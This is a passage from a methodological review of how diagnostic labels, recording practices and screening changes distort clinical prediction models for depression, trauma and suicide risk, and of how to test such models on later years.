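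Questionnaires and interviews identify partly different people as depressed. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* compared the PHQ-9, scored by its diagnostic rule, with a structured interview in 4,483 German adults. The questionnaire identified 2.7% as depressed and the interview 3.9%, but only 1.5% met both definitions. Researchers generally regard a validated interview as the better label. *Comparison of depression prevalence estimates in meta-analyses* explains that they often use questionnaires because interviews take more time and money.

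A developer can also combine several kinds of evidence. *GWAS analysis of a depression cohort defined by an EHR-phenotyping algorithm* used codes, procedures, medication and strict timing rules to sort patients into cases and controls. In a check of 1,999 cases and 4,268 controls, all were classified correctly. That accuracy does not extend to patients who fit neither definition, but a clinic has to make predictions for them too.

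Leaving out unclear cases can make a model look far better than it is. *Interpretable machine learning for depression symptom classification in NHANES* tested a model on US survey participants, counting a PHQ-9 score of 5 or more as positive. The model was almost perfect on 5,000 clear-cut cases, which the researchers had selected partly by how confident another model was about them. Among all 37,959 participants, its accuracy was 67.8%. The published error rates imply that about a quarter of participants were positive, so labeling everyone negative would have been about 75% accurate.

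The best label depends on what the prediction is for. A hospital that wants to forecast its billing can reasonably predict codes. A clinic that wants to find people with untreated depression or trauma needs a label that does not depend on someone having already noticed the problem, such as a questionnaire that every patient completes.

### One group of patients, three labels

In *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, Tonge and Adams (2026) directly tested how much the label matters. They used records from 2012 to 2019 from a US network of community health centres, where about two thirds of patients had incomes below the federal poverty level. The final sample had 644,387 adults, and each adult's PHQ-9 score came from their first visit with a valid score.

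Of these adults, 43% scored 10 or more, the usual cut-off for moderate depression, but only 19% had a depression code. Even if every patient with a code had scored at least 10, 56% of those at or above the cut-off would have had no code. Among the 8,066 patients who scored 26 or 27, the two highest possible scores, 55.5% had no code.

False positives on the PHQ-9 probably don't explain this gap. With the accuracy figures given earlier, the Rogan-Gladen correction lowers the 43% only to about 40%. The true figure could be lower, because Tonge and Adams selected patients with mental disorders or conditions such as diabetes, and physical illness can raise scores by causing tiredness and poor sleep.

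They then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no splits, on each of three labels. For the patient's own report, they used only scores of 26 or 27, to be nearly certain that the patient was depressed. They trained each tree on 70% of the sample and tested it on the other 30%:

| | Depression code | PHQ-9 score of 26 or 27 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the label | 18.9% | 1.3% | About 0.6% |
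| AUC | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Labelled patients the model found | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| Flagged patients who had the label | 37% | 3% | 1% |
| Most influential features | Anxiety diagnosis, White race, unmarried, smoking, female | Younger age, anxiety diagnosis, unmarried, systolic and diastolic blood pressure | Younger age, anxiety diagnosis, unmarried, no hypertension, heterosexual |

All three models were weak, with almost the same AUC. Among flagged patients, the share who had the label was much higher for the model trained on codes, mainly because codes were more common. For all three models, flagged patients were roughly twice as likely to have the label as the average patient. When Tonge and Adams lowered the questionnaire cut-off to 20, the model found 49% of labelled patients but also flagged more people without the label.

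The models differed more in their top features than in their accuracy. Race, smoking and sex were among the top five features only for the model trained on codes. Tonge and Adams cite research in which doctors diagnosed mental health problems less often in Black patients than in White patients, and differences in prevalence did not fully explain the gap. A model trained on codes could learn that pattern and underestimate Black patients' risk. But real differences in depression could also make race influential, and the study did not separate the two explanations.

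Each model missed at least two thirds of the patients who had the label it was trained to predict. Tonge and Adams did not report errors by race, sex or age, so their results don't show which groups each model served worst. The clearest failure was among patients with the most severe symptoms. More than half of them had no code, so when the model trained on codes gave one of these uncoded patients a low risk, that prediction counted as correct in the usual scores.

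Their results probably apply to many other models. In a review they cite, only one of 19 studies that used machine learning to identify depression from health records relied on patients' own reports. But their own analysis pooled eight years of data, so they could not test which label stayed most stable over time.

### How one form can link two unrelated conditions

Changes in recording can also create false relationships between features and labels. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 new patients in each of two years. Each year, 20% have a trauma history and 20% have depression, and neither makes the other more likely. In the first year, staff record 10% of the trauma histories and 25% of the depression cases. In the second year, every patient fills in an intake form that asks about both, and staff record 60% of the trauma histories and 75% of the depression cases.

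| | Trauma recorded | Depression recorded | Both recorded | Depression rate if trauma recorded | Depression rate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 | 500 | 10 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Year 2 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 180 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Both years | 1,400 | 2,000 | 190 | 13.6% | 9.7% |

Within each year, recorded depression is equally common among patients with and without recorded trauma. In the pooled data, it is 1.4 times as common among patients with recorded trauma, because 86% of them came in the second year, when staff also recorded more depression. The same thing would happen in data pooled from two clinics if only one used the form.

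A model trained on the pooled data would treat trauma as a risk factor for depression. In the third year, with the form still in use, it would predict a 13.6% risk for patients with recorded trauma and 9.7% for everyone else. In both groups, staff would record depression in 15% of patients, while 20% would have it.

Trauma and mental illness are probably related, but the way they are recorded can exaggerate the link in clinical data. In *Sexual Trauma, Polygenic Scores, and Mental Health Diagnoses and Outcomes*, Lake, Zhou and colleagues (2024) searched the notes of 96,002 patients at two US medical centres for disclosures of sexual trauma. They found disclosures for 2% of patients, although surveys suggest that at least a quarter of Americans have experienced sexual trauma. Patients with a recorded disclosure had 9 to 18 times the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, depending on the group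 studied, and about 11 to 12 times the odds of a major depression diagnosis.

These ratios are much larger than the usual estimate. *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records* (Holderness, Atwood et al., 2023) cites evidence that childhood physical or sexual abuse makes a later psychiatric disorder two to three times as likely. Patients with a recorded disclosure may have had worse experiences or more severe symptoms than others with a trauma history, but psychiatric staff also ask about trauma more often. If 30% of patients with depression and 30% of everyone else had a trauma history, and staff recorded 33% of those histories in the first group and 3.3% in the second, the odds ratio would be 11 even with no link between trauma and depression.

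Lake and colleagues checked for this by excluding patients who had a psychiatric visit on the day they first disclosed trauma, nearly a third of those with a disclosure. The associations remained. The check is useful but incomplete, because a patient in psychiatric care may tell another doctor about the trauma on a different day, and patients with disclosures generally had longer and fuller records.

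A diagnosis such as PTSD can also lead staff to record a patient's past trauma, which a model then uses to predict that same diagnosis. Mason, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Applying neural network algorithms to ascertain reported experiences of violence* that staff may similarly ask detailed questions about a patient's past when they suspect a mood or personality disorder. Developers should therefore use only trauma entries recorded before the diagnosis, and preferably before the assessment that led to it.

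### Information carried by the act of measuring

Whether a clinician ordered a test can predict a patient's outcome, regardless of the result. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, review ways to use this information in risk models. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 laboratory tests among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. In a further comparison of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did for 118.

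For example, doctors rarely order a white blood cell count at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about the patient. Of patients who had a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived three years, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m.

Counts of codes, tests and prescriptions are a rough measure of illness. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found that among patients who had anaesthesia, those in poor health had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on almost seven times as many. But counts also rise when a clinic schedules more visits or an AI scribe lists more diagnoses per visit. A yes-or-no feature is less sensitive to such changes, though it loses information about severity.

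Empty fields can also be informative. In the London mental health records that Mason and colleagues studied, 24% of patients whose ethnicity was "not stated" had a record of violence against them, compared with 50% to 62% in every other ethnic group. Many of the "not stated" patients probably had only brief contact with the service, so staff learned little about them. They are unlikely to have experienced so much less violence than other patients.

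Whether a patient was asked a screening question can be a useful input, depending on why clinicians ask it. Knowing that a patient completed a depression questionnaire is useful when clinicians give it only to patients they are worried about, but not once they screen everyone.

Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, simulated this change. In the data used to build the models, clinicians measured a predictor in about half of 20,000 artificial patients, mostly those at higher risk. One model included a feature showing whether the measurement was missing. Another used imputation, which fills in missing values with estimates. Groenwold then applied both to new patients under different measurement practices:

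| Practice when the model is in use | AUC with missingness feature | Average error in predicted risk | AUC with imputation | Average error in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.70 | −0.4 points | 0.62 | −0.5 points |
| Everyone measured | 0.66 | +10.4 points | 0.66 | −4.2 points |
| A random half measured | 0.54 | −2.4 points | 0.66 | −4.3 points |

The missingness feature helped prediction while measurement practice stayed the same. When everyone was measured, as in universal screening, predicted risks were about 10 percentage points too high because the model had learned that measured patients were at higher risk. When measurement became random, the model ranked patients by risk little better than chance. Imputation was less accurate before practice changed but was less affected by these changes. Its results may be too favourable, though, because it used patients'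 outcomes, which nobody would know when making a real prediction.

A model can change the testing practice it depends on. Groenwold warns that once doctors learn that ordering a test affects the risk score, they may order it for different patients. This is more likely with a printed score chart, which shows doctors every item, than with software that calculates the risk in the background.

A feature that records whether a patient was asked or tested is reasonable in a hospital alarm that staff check and update often, provided that clinicians still decide whom to test. It is a poor choice for a depression model that a clinic expects to use for years while expanding screening.

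### Four ways to treat unstable inputs

Grouping related codes helps when clinicians move patients from one code to another. *Childhood adversity and mental health admission patterns prior to young person suicide* used a published grouping system to combine ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes in Scottish hospital records from 1981 to 2017. Grouping loses detail, such as the difference between suspected and confirmed abuse. A group's recorded frequency can also jump when the coding system changes, as happened with about one in six groups in the US insurance claims described earlier. Grouping also can't correct for a change in how often clinicians ask about a problem.

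Adding calendar year as a feature removes the false link in the two-year example, because trauma and depression are unrelated within each year. But the training data doesn't include the year in which the clinic will use the model, so the developer must guess which earlier year it will resemble. The year feature also absorbs any real change in illness between years. Adding the year doesn't remove the false link if recording differs between patients in the same year. If only half the patients in year 2 had filled in the form, that year alone would have shown the same 13.6% and 9.7% as the pooled data.

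Including screening status, meaning whether each patient completed the form, as an input solves that problem. The model in the example would then predict 15% for everyone who filled in the form, which matches the recorded rate. This requires an accurate history of who completed which forms, which many older records lack. If clinicians chose whom to screen, screening status will also reflect their suspicions and push predictions too high once screening becomes universal. A developer can avoid this by training only on patients from clinics that already screened everyone, but the sample will be smaller and more recent.

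Dropping an unstable item is the simplest option, but it usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A developer can measure the loss by training the model with and without the item. It also helps to train a model only on the pattern of what clinicians measured. If that model performs almost as well as the full one, most of the predictive power comes from clinicians' habits. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, includes control analyses that measure the contribution of testing patterns. Dropping one item may not be enough, because other items can contain the same information. A model without the "questionnaire given" field could still learn from the billing code for screening whether the questionnaire was given.

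For a model meant to last several years, screening status is usually the best of the four if the clinic recorded it reliably and did not choose whom to screen. Grouping is worth adding whenever the data span a change in code version. Calendar year is more useful for checking whether an association is false than as a feature in the final model.

### What language models recover from notes

Language models can turn clinical notes into labels or features, which greatly reduces dependence on codes. *Improving Social Determinants of Health Documentation in French EHRs* (2025) used one to extract 13 kinds of information about patients' social circumstances. The model identified 95.8% of the patients who had such information, compared with 2.8% for ICD-10 codes. Using codes for early years and extraction for later ones would therefore create a very large false rise. To avoid this, the same version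 of the extractor should process the notes from every year.

An extractor can find only what clinicians wrote. In *Childhood sexual abuse in patients with severe mental Illness*, Werbeloff, Thygesen and colleagues (2021) used a simpler method, searching the records of 7,000 London patients for set phrases. They read 100 of the notes the search selected, and 95 described childhood sexual abuse. But the search found a history of abuse for only 8.8% of patients, compared with 26.3% in studies that gave questionnaires to people with psychosis. The search may have missed some wording, but much of the gap probably comes from abuse that was never recorded.

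Even a perfect extractor would leave a false trend in place. In the trauma clinic from the start of the report, where true prevalence never changed, clinicians coded only 80% of disclosures. If they wrote all of them in the notes, a perfect extractor would find the rest:

| | 30% asked | 80% asked | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded prevalence from codes | 3.9% | 9.1% | × 2.3 |
| Recorded prevalence from notes | 4.9% | 11.4% | × 2.3 |

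The extractor finds more cases in both years, but the false rise is just as steep.

The way clinicians ask also affects what patients disclose. *Electronic Health Record–Based Screening for Intimate Partner Violence* (Lenert, Rheingold and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial in which patients answered questions about violence privately on the examination-room computer instead of aloud. The share of patients screened rose from 45% to 65%, and the share found to have experienced partner violence in the past year rose from 0.1% to 1.5%. Wider screening alone would have raised the 0.1% only to about 0.14%. Most of the additional patients had probably kept silent under the old method, so a language model reading the older notes would have found no mention of the violence.

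Extractors also make errors. Mason and colleagues used a language model that had done well in earlier tests at identifying notes about violence against the patient. But when they checked samples of notes by type of violence, only 72% of the physical and domestic cases and 62% of the sexual ones were correct. One reason is that the model labelled whole documents, so it could confuse violence against the patient with violence by the patient in the same note. Mason and colleagues consider the model suitable for research on large groups but not for decisions about individuals.

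Newer language models can read more context, but they may infer things that nobody wrote. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) found that they tended to report drug use when a note mentioned only smoking or alcohol. Prompting the models to reason from explicit evidence reduced these errors. If a clinic added a smoking question to its intake form, such errors could make extracted drug use rise.

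Mental health notes are especially difficult because clinicians often describe risks indirectly or by what is absent, as *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* explains. Even specialists disagree about which passages to mark. In a study by Holderness and colleagues, pairs of specialists who marked up the same psychiatric notes had an agreement score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. Developers should therefore check an extractor against human readers on notes from several different years, because its errors may change as the style of the notes changes.

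Extractors can also help measure how often clinicians ask, if developers have them record denials. The search by Werbeloff and colleagues deliberately excluded phrases such as "nil csa" (no childhood sexual abuse), which grouped patients who had said no with patients nobody had asked. A language model can instead sort each record into "yes", "no" and "not mentioned", which provides the rough measure of asking described earlier, even for old notes with no screening field.

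## Testing a model on later years

A model with a well-chosen label and stable features can still lose accuracy as recording practices change. Temporal validation measures this loss by training the model on earlier years and testing it on later ones. Many developers instead train on a random share of patients and test on the rest, so both groups come from the same years.

### Why a random split hides the problem

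The model in the earlier intake-form example learned from two pooled years, and the clinic used the form only in the second. If the developer holds back a random half of the patients for testing, that half has the same mix of years as the training half, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. In the third year, when every patient fills in the form, its predictions are far too low:

| Test patients | Average predicted risk | Patients with recorded depression | AUC |
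|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of years 1 and 2 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.51 |
| Year 3 | 10.2% | 15.0% | 0.50 |

The gap can be much larger in real data. In MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, each patient's dates are shifted by a random amount to protect privacy, so most researchers can't sort the patients by year. For *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the real years for 21,877 stays between 2001 and 2012. They trained models to predict from the first 24 hours whether a patient would die in intensive care. One of them, a random forest (which averages many decision trees), had an AUC of 0.82 with a random split. When they tested it on each year after retraining it on all earlier years, its AUC averaged 0.76.

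Most of the damage came in 2008, when the hospital changed its record software and every measurement got a new item number. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. Even a model retrained on all earlier years had never seen the new numbers. Nestor and colleagues then had the 181 items grouped by hand into 68 clinical measurements, so that both heart rate items counted as heart rate:

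| Model | Largest fall in AUC, original items | Largest fall in AUC, grouped items |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D (neural network) | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With grouped items, the random forest's AUC was 0.86 on a random split and 0.85 on later years, so the random split was misleading mainly because of the item numbers. The change in item numbers was extreme, since almost every input disappeared at once. Wider screening or a new coding rule usually alters only a few inputs.

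Where recording and care are steadier, testing on later years gives results similar to testing on a random split. *Nationwide prediction of type 2 diabetes comorbidities*, a Danish study, ran its whole analysis both ways for patients diagnosed between 2000 and 2010. AUCs from the random split were consistently but not significantly higher. A fertility-treatment model in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* was trained on data from 2019–2022 and was only slightly less accurate on data from 2023–2024.

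### Setting up the test

The dated list of recording changes shows where to split the data. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* split its insurance claims at the switch to ICD-10. Its researchers had converted all the old codes to new ones with the official conversion tables before training, but AUC still dropped suddenly, as described earlier. A model therefore needs testing across the change even if the codes have been converted. A second split at a date with no known change provides a comparison. If the model loses just as much accuracy there, the recording change is probably not the main cause.

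The training data also have to end early enough for the outcomes to be known. If a model predicts self-harm within 90 days, the follow-up for a visit in September 2015 would start under one coding system and end under the other. The suicide-risk models that Walker and colleagues tested, described below, used visits up to 30 June 2015, so the last 90-day window closed just before the switch.

After the split, the developer can train in several ways. Nestor and colleagues compared training once on the first two years, retraining each year on the previous year alone, and retraining each year on all earlier years. Training once shows what happens if a clinic installs a model and never retrains it. *EHRtemporalVariability* suggests that, after a sudden change, developers compare a model trained only on the most recent data with one trained on all the data.

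A fall in AUC from one year to the next does not prove that a model has aged, because patients in some years are harder to rank. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, therefore test last year's model and a newly trained model on the same new patients. They count a shift only if the new model is significantly better and its AUC is more than 0.01 higher. Two of their outcomes show why this matters:

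- **Slow blood clotting.** The 2017 model's AUC fell in 2018, but a new model did no better, so retraining would not have helped.
- **Colonoscopy.** The share of patients who had one within three months fell from 1.2% to 0.8% in 2020. The 2019 model's AUC was higher in 2020 than it had been in 2019, but a new model did much better still.

Evaluations should report both AUC and calibration for every test year. Nestor and colleagues cite a nine-year study of kidney injury in which models largely kept their ability to rank patients by risk while their calibration got worse. Evaluations should also check calibration separately for patients at high, medium and low predicted risk, because errors in a small high-risk group barely affect the average.

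Results by subgroup can reveal a change that is hard to see in the total. In 2019, the share of insured patients who received an inpatient consultation fell from 0.52% to 0.35%, but among those with heart failure it fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Ji and colleagues link this to Medicare, which had stopped paying for these consultations and covers many heart failure patients. A model that had learned to associate heart failure with consultations would have been least accurate for that group.

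The pattern of results often suggests where to look next:

| Result in later years | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| AUC is steady, but recorded and predicted rates separate suddenly | The label changed, or the outcome became more or less common | Coding rules, and a second label |
| The old model's AUC is below a new model's | Features changed their frequency or meaning | Each feature's frequency by month |
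| Old and new models both do worse | Patients became harder to rank, or the label became less accurate | A sample of charts |
| Only one clinic or group is affected | A local form, scribe or payment rule | That clinic's list of changes |

Small numbers of outcomes limit how finely a developer can divide the data. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) tested a suicide prediction model on 3.75 million later visits, of which 710 were followed by a suicide within 90 days. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC still ran from 0.77 to 0.85. Results for a single year or ethnic group would have been less precise.

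Some methodologists advise against splitting data by time while a model is in development. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* points out that a model trained on the older years may not suit current patients, while one trained on the newer years can be tested only on past data. One compromise is to use the split to estimate how quickly this type of model loses accuracy, then train the final version on all suitable years. Because the estimate applies to the method rather than the exact model the clinic installs, that model still needs testing on new patients.

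### When the label itself has changed

A test on later years compares a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, so a change in how clinicians record the outcome can make an accurate model appear inaccurate. Ji and colleagues found an example in kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, laboratories changed the formula they used to estimate kidney function, and results from the new formula had a different code. A model trained in 2017 to predict a low result under the old code could correctly identify a patient with poor kidney function in 2018, but the test would count the prediction as wrong because the low result was under the new code.

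Combining all six codes for the test into one outcome solved the problem. The combined outcome's frequency stayed between about 2.5% and 3.1% over the years. The 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 patients, so the older model's apparent failure came from the label.

Self-harm models are harder to test on later years because recorded cases rose by about half at the switch to ICD-10, and no combination of codes fully removes the jump. Suppose a model predicted an average risk of 1.0% before the switch, matching the recorded rate. If patients harmed themselves just as often afterwards, the recorded rate would be 1.5%, and a model still predicting 1.0% would seem to underestimate risk by a third.

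A change in the label can also hide a real failure. If self-harm fell by a third while recording improved by half, the recorded rate would stay at 1.0% and the model would still look calibrated, even though predictions that were right for the old level of self-harm would now be too high.

Repeating the test with a second label helps detect both errors. *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide* counted deaths coded as suicide, then repeated the analysis with deaths of undetermined intent included. If a model performs well under one definition and poorly under the other, the developer should find out how coders chose between suicide and undetermined intent before attributing the poor result to the model.

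The pandemic affected many labels at once. In Ji and colleagues' data, diagnoses of diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol became less common in 2020, but prescriptions for drugs that treat them rose. Probably just as many people were ill, but fewer went to routine appointments. A diabetes model tested on 2020 diagnoses could therefore seem to overestimate risk, because many patients had diabetes that nobody recorded that year.

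### Suicide-risk models that held up

Models that predict suicide and self-harm are rarely tested on later patients. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had validated fewer than 10% of such models on outside data, and that only a minority of studies assessed calibration.

*Evaluation of Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Models on Contemporary Data* (Walker, Shortreed and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the largest tests. The models were built on visits to seven US health systems from 2009 to mid-2015. They predict suicide attempts and suicide deaths in the 90 days after a visit to a mental health specialist or a general medical visit with a mental health or substance use diagnosis. The test used visits from 2014 to 2017. For suicide attempts, it included only the roughly 6.4 million visits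 after the switch to ICD-10.

| Outcome and type of visit | Original AUC | AUC on later visits |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, specialist | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| Attempt, general medical | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Death, specialist | 0.861 | 0.806 |
| Death, general medical | 0.833 | 0.804 |

The ranking for suicide attempts was as good as before, but the ranking for deaths after specialist visits was clearly worse, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. The death results are based on 356 suicides, and the attempt results on 9,109 attempts.

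Walker and colleagues describe the models as well calibrated, which is true for most patients but not for those at the highest predicted risk. Among specialist visits:

| Group by predicted risk | Attempts, predicted | Attempts, observed | Deaths, predicted | Deaths, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 17.4% | 12.0% | 0.84% | 0.48% |
| Next 0.5% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 0.36% | 0.35% |
| Next 4% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
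| Next 5% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.07% | 0.05% |

For every 1,000 visits in the top group, the model predicted that 174 would be followed by an attempt, and the records showed 120. The error was proportionally larger for deaths after general medical visits, where the top group had a predicted rate of 0.50% and an observed rate of 0.13%. A model can therefore have a steady AUC and good average calibration but still be wrong about the groups clinics are most likely to act on. These errors may come from overfitting rather than a change over time, because a model that fits chance patterns in its training data tends to exaggerate the highest risks.

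These results are more impressive if recording changed between the two periods. The share of specialist visits with a recent answer to the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts appears to have risen from 20% to 48%, and the share of general medical visits from 11% to 27%. The table that compares the two samples shows falls instead, apparently because its columns were printed in reverse order. Another table in the same paper gives 48% and 27% for the later sample, and according to the text, use of the question at visits more than doubled. Coley and colleagues, who used specialist visits from the same seven systems, also found a large rise in the share of visits with a PHQ-9 in the previous year, from 13.5% to 43.3%.

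The attempt models' performance thus held up despite both a new coding system and a large expansion of screening. The death models may have been more vulnerable because PHQ-9 items made up about a third of their predictors. Walker and colleagues suggest that wider use of the questionnaire may have changed how a recorded score relates to risk. At first, clinicians used it at their own discretion, typically for patients with more severe symptoms.

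Coley and colleagues' counts only weakly support this explanation. Among visits with an answer to the suicide question, 75% had the answer "not at all" in 2009–2014 and 76% in 2015–2017. The share with suicidal thoughts on more than half the days or nearly every day fell from 9.5% to 8.1%. By this measure, the patients who answered were only a little less severely ill than before. Walker and colleagues also note that models of very rare outcomes are more prone to overfitting, which seems at least as likely an explanation.

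Coley and colleagues' own model of suicide deaths also had a lower AUC on later visits (0.81) than in a random held-out sample (0.85), although the confidence intervals overlap. They conclude that the random sample accurately estimated later performance, but with so few deaths, the data are also compatible with a moderate decline.

Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023) took a self-harm prediction model trained on visits between 2009 and mid-2015 and tested it on about 13.1 million specialist visits from late 2015 to 2019 in four large health systems. Its AUC was between 0.840 and 0.849, compared with 0.851 originally, and its calibration was similar. They also trained a new model for each year from 2015 to 2019. These had AUCs of 0.790 to 0.853, so retraining brought no clear benefit. Questionnaire items appeared more often in the models for later years, when more patients had scores on record.

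### Suicide-risk models that decayed

In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much more ageing. They used records of 412,943 patients with a mental health diagnosis at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Massachusetts, and 235,097 at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. For each patient, they picked one visit at random and predicted whether a suicide attempt would follow within a year. The inputs were age, sex, race and 103 other items such as diagnoses and drugs, most of them counts over the previous year.

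Their method, ADAPT, aims to make a model last longer without retraining. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to half of the current year's patients.
2. Mix these models by taking weighted averages of their coefficients, and keep only the mixtures that predict well enough for the other half of the current patients. These mixtures stand for plausible futures.
3. Choose the model whose worst performance across those futures is as good as possible.

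An approximation turns the last step into a simple calculation. Let b₀ be the coefficients of the current-year model and b those of a mixture that passed the second step. ADAPT picks the b that minimizes

(b₀ − b)ᵀ H (b₀ − b)

where H reflects how strongly changes in the coefficients affect the model's fit. In other words, it picks the acceptable mixture closest to the current-year model. Under the published rule for what is acceptable, the current-year model itself passes if it predicts at least as well for the held-out patients as the best mixture of older models, and ADAPT then leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it moves towards the older models. This protects against a small or unusual current year, but it can't anticipate a change unlike anything in the past.

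The derivation also assumes that the inputs keep the same distribution and only their relation to the outcome changes. Wider screening and new codes break that assumption, so the tests on real records are more informative than the theory.

Xiong and colleagues measured ageing by comparing an older model with a new one on the same year's patients:

loss = (AUC of new model − AUC of older model) / (AUC of new model − 0.5)

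They averaged this over the available years. Subtracting 0.5 makes the loss a share of the model's advantage over chance. If a new model has an AUC of 0.85 and an older one 0.82, the loss is 0.03/0.35, or 8.6%.

They compared ADAPT with four other ways of training. The results for Mass General Brigham were:

| Method | What it learns from | Average AUC, same year | Average AUC of older models on 2020 patients | Loss after eight years |
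|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Acceptable mixtures of past and current models | 0.815 | 0.881 | 7.65% |
| Pooled | All years up to the current one, together | 0.800 | 0.846 | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | The current year, pulled towards similar earlier years | 0.794 | 0.850 | 18.0% |
| Single-year | The current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | Over 17% |
| Maximin | The worst case across all years | 0.730 | 0.808 | 5.16% |

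Maximin lost the least performance over time but was the least accurate from the start, so a low loss alone is not a reason to choose a method. For ADAPT, a loss of 7.65% is about 0.025 on the AUC scale if the new model has an AUC of 0.833, the lowest in the relevant years.

The period around the ICD-10 switch could matter a lot for the pooled model. Its AUC on 2020 patients was 0.888 when its training data ran to 2019 and 0.824 when the data stopped in 2015. ADAPT's AUC fell only slightly at the switch, from 0.869 with 2016 as its current year to 0.863 with 2015.

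ADAPT also did best when Xiong and colleagues applied the Massachusetts models to Duke patients. Its average AUC there was 0.846 in the same year, and it lost 2.64% after two years, compared with 11.5% for single-year models. In simulated data with a sudden change halfway through, every method did worse when trained on data from before the change and tested on data from after it, but ADAPT's performance fell the least.

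### Why the results disagree

The two groups of studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Walker and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Members of health systems that also insure them | Patients of a hospital network |
| Unit | Every eligible visit | One random visit per patient |
| Outcome | Self-harm or injury of undetermined intent, within 90 days | Codes for suicide attempts, within a year |
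| Main inputs | Whether an event occurred, over periods of up to five years | Counts over one year |
| Old model compared with | Its own original AUC | A new model in the same year |

The last difference looks important because, with all five methods, older models had a higher average AUC on 2020 patients than on patients from their own training year. The 2020 patients were evidently easier to rank. Someone who compared the older models only with their original AUCs would have found no ageing.

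However, this can't explain Simon and colleagues' results, because they also trained new models. Their published ranges allow a loss of at most 3.7% over about four years on Xiong and colleagues' measure, based on comparing their best new model (0.853) with the old model's worst result (0.840). The pooled models at Mass General Brigham lost 5.14% after only two years.

Sample size is the best-supported explanation. Single-year models at Mass General Brigham were less accurate than pooled ones even in the year they were trained, before later changes in the data could affect them. The single-year models had 14,380 patients to draw on in 2010, whereas Coley and colleagues had 9.6 million visits from the seven systems that Walker and colleagues studied. The coefficients of the ten most influential features also varied more from year to year in the single-year models than in the pooled ones, as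 expected if the single-year models partly fit noise.

Sample size also distorts the measure of model ageing, because the hospital network's data grew over time. A pooled model from 2010 could use about 72,000 patients, and one from 2018 about 259,000, so some of the older model's disadvantage must come from having less data rather than from its age. The size of this effect is unknown, but Xiong and colleagues could estimate it by training every model on the same number of patients.

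**The choice of predictors** is a plausible explanation that nobody has tested. Xiong and colleagues relied mostly on counts, which are more sensitive to changes in recording than yes-or-no items. Walker and colleagues' models also used five years of history, which may have made a difference. For a visit in 2016, most of that history was still in ICD-9, so many inputs looked much as they had in training. This effect should have faded by 2019, but Simon and colleagues still found little loss of performance, so the long history is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

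Another conjecture involves **outcome codes**. Walker and colleagues counted both self-harm and injuries of undetermined intent, which would partly cancel the shift between these codes at the ICD-10 switch. Their recorded attempt rates were similar in the two periods. If the Mass General Brigham code list captured a different mix of patients after 2015, older models would have been predicting a slightly different outcome.

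Sampling probably matters less for AUC. Xiong and colleagues kept every patient with an attempt and, for each one, 20 randomly chosen patients without an attempt. Random selection leaves the ranking about the same, but it fixes the share of attempts at 1 in 21 every year, so the sample cannot show whether predicted risks matched real ones, and they report no calibration. Walker and colleagues' test included new visits by some of the same people whose earlier visits had trained the models. This might have made the results look better, although a clinic using such a model will also see many of the same patients again.

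Differences between the health systems could also contribute, though this too is conjecture. A hospital network's records may miss care that a patient received elsewhere, while an insurer's claims show it, and what the records miss can change as hospitals join the network or patients move. Both groups were also assessing their own work. Walker and colleagues belong to the collaboration that built the models they tested, and Xiong and colleagues invented ADAPT.

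The studies suggest that a suicide-attempt model trained on millions of visits can keep its ability to rank patients by risk for several years, even through a change of coding system. They give much less reason to expect this of a model trained on one hospital's records from a single year.

### Other outcomes and newer models

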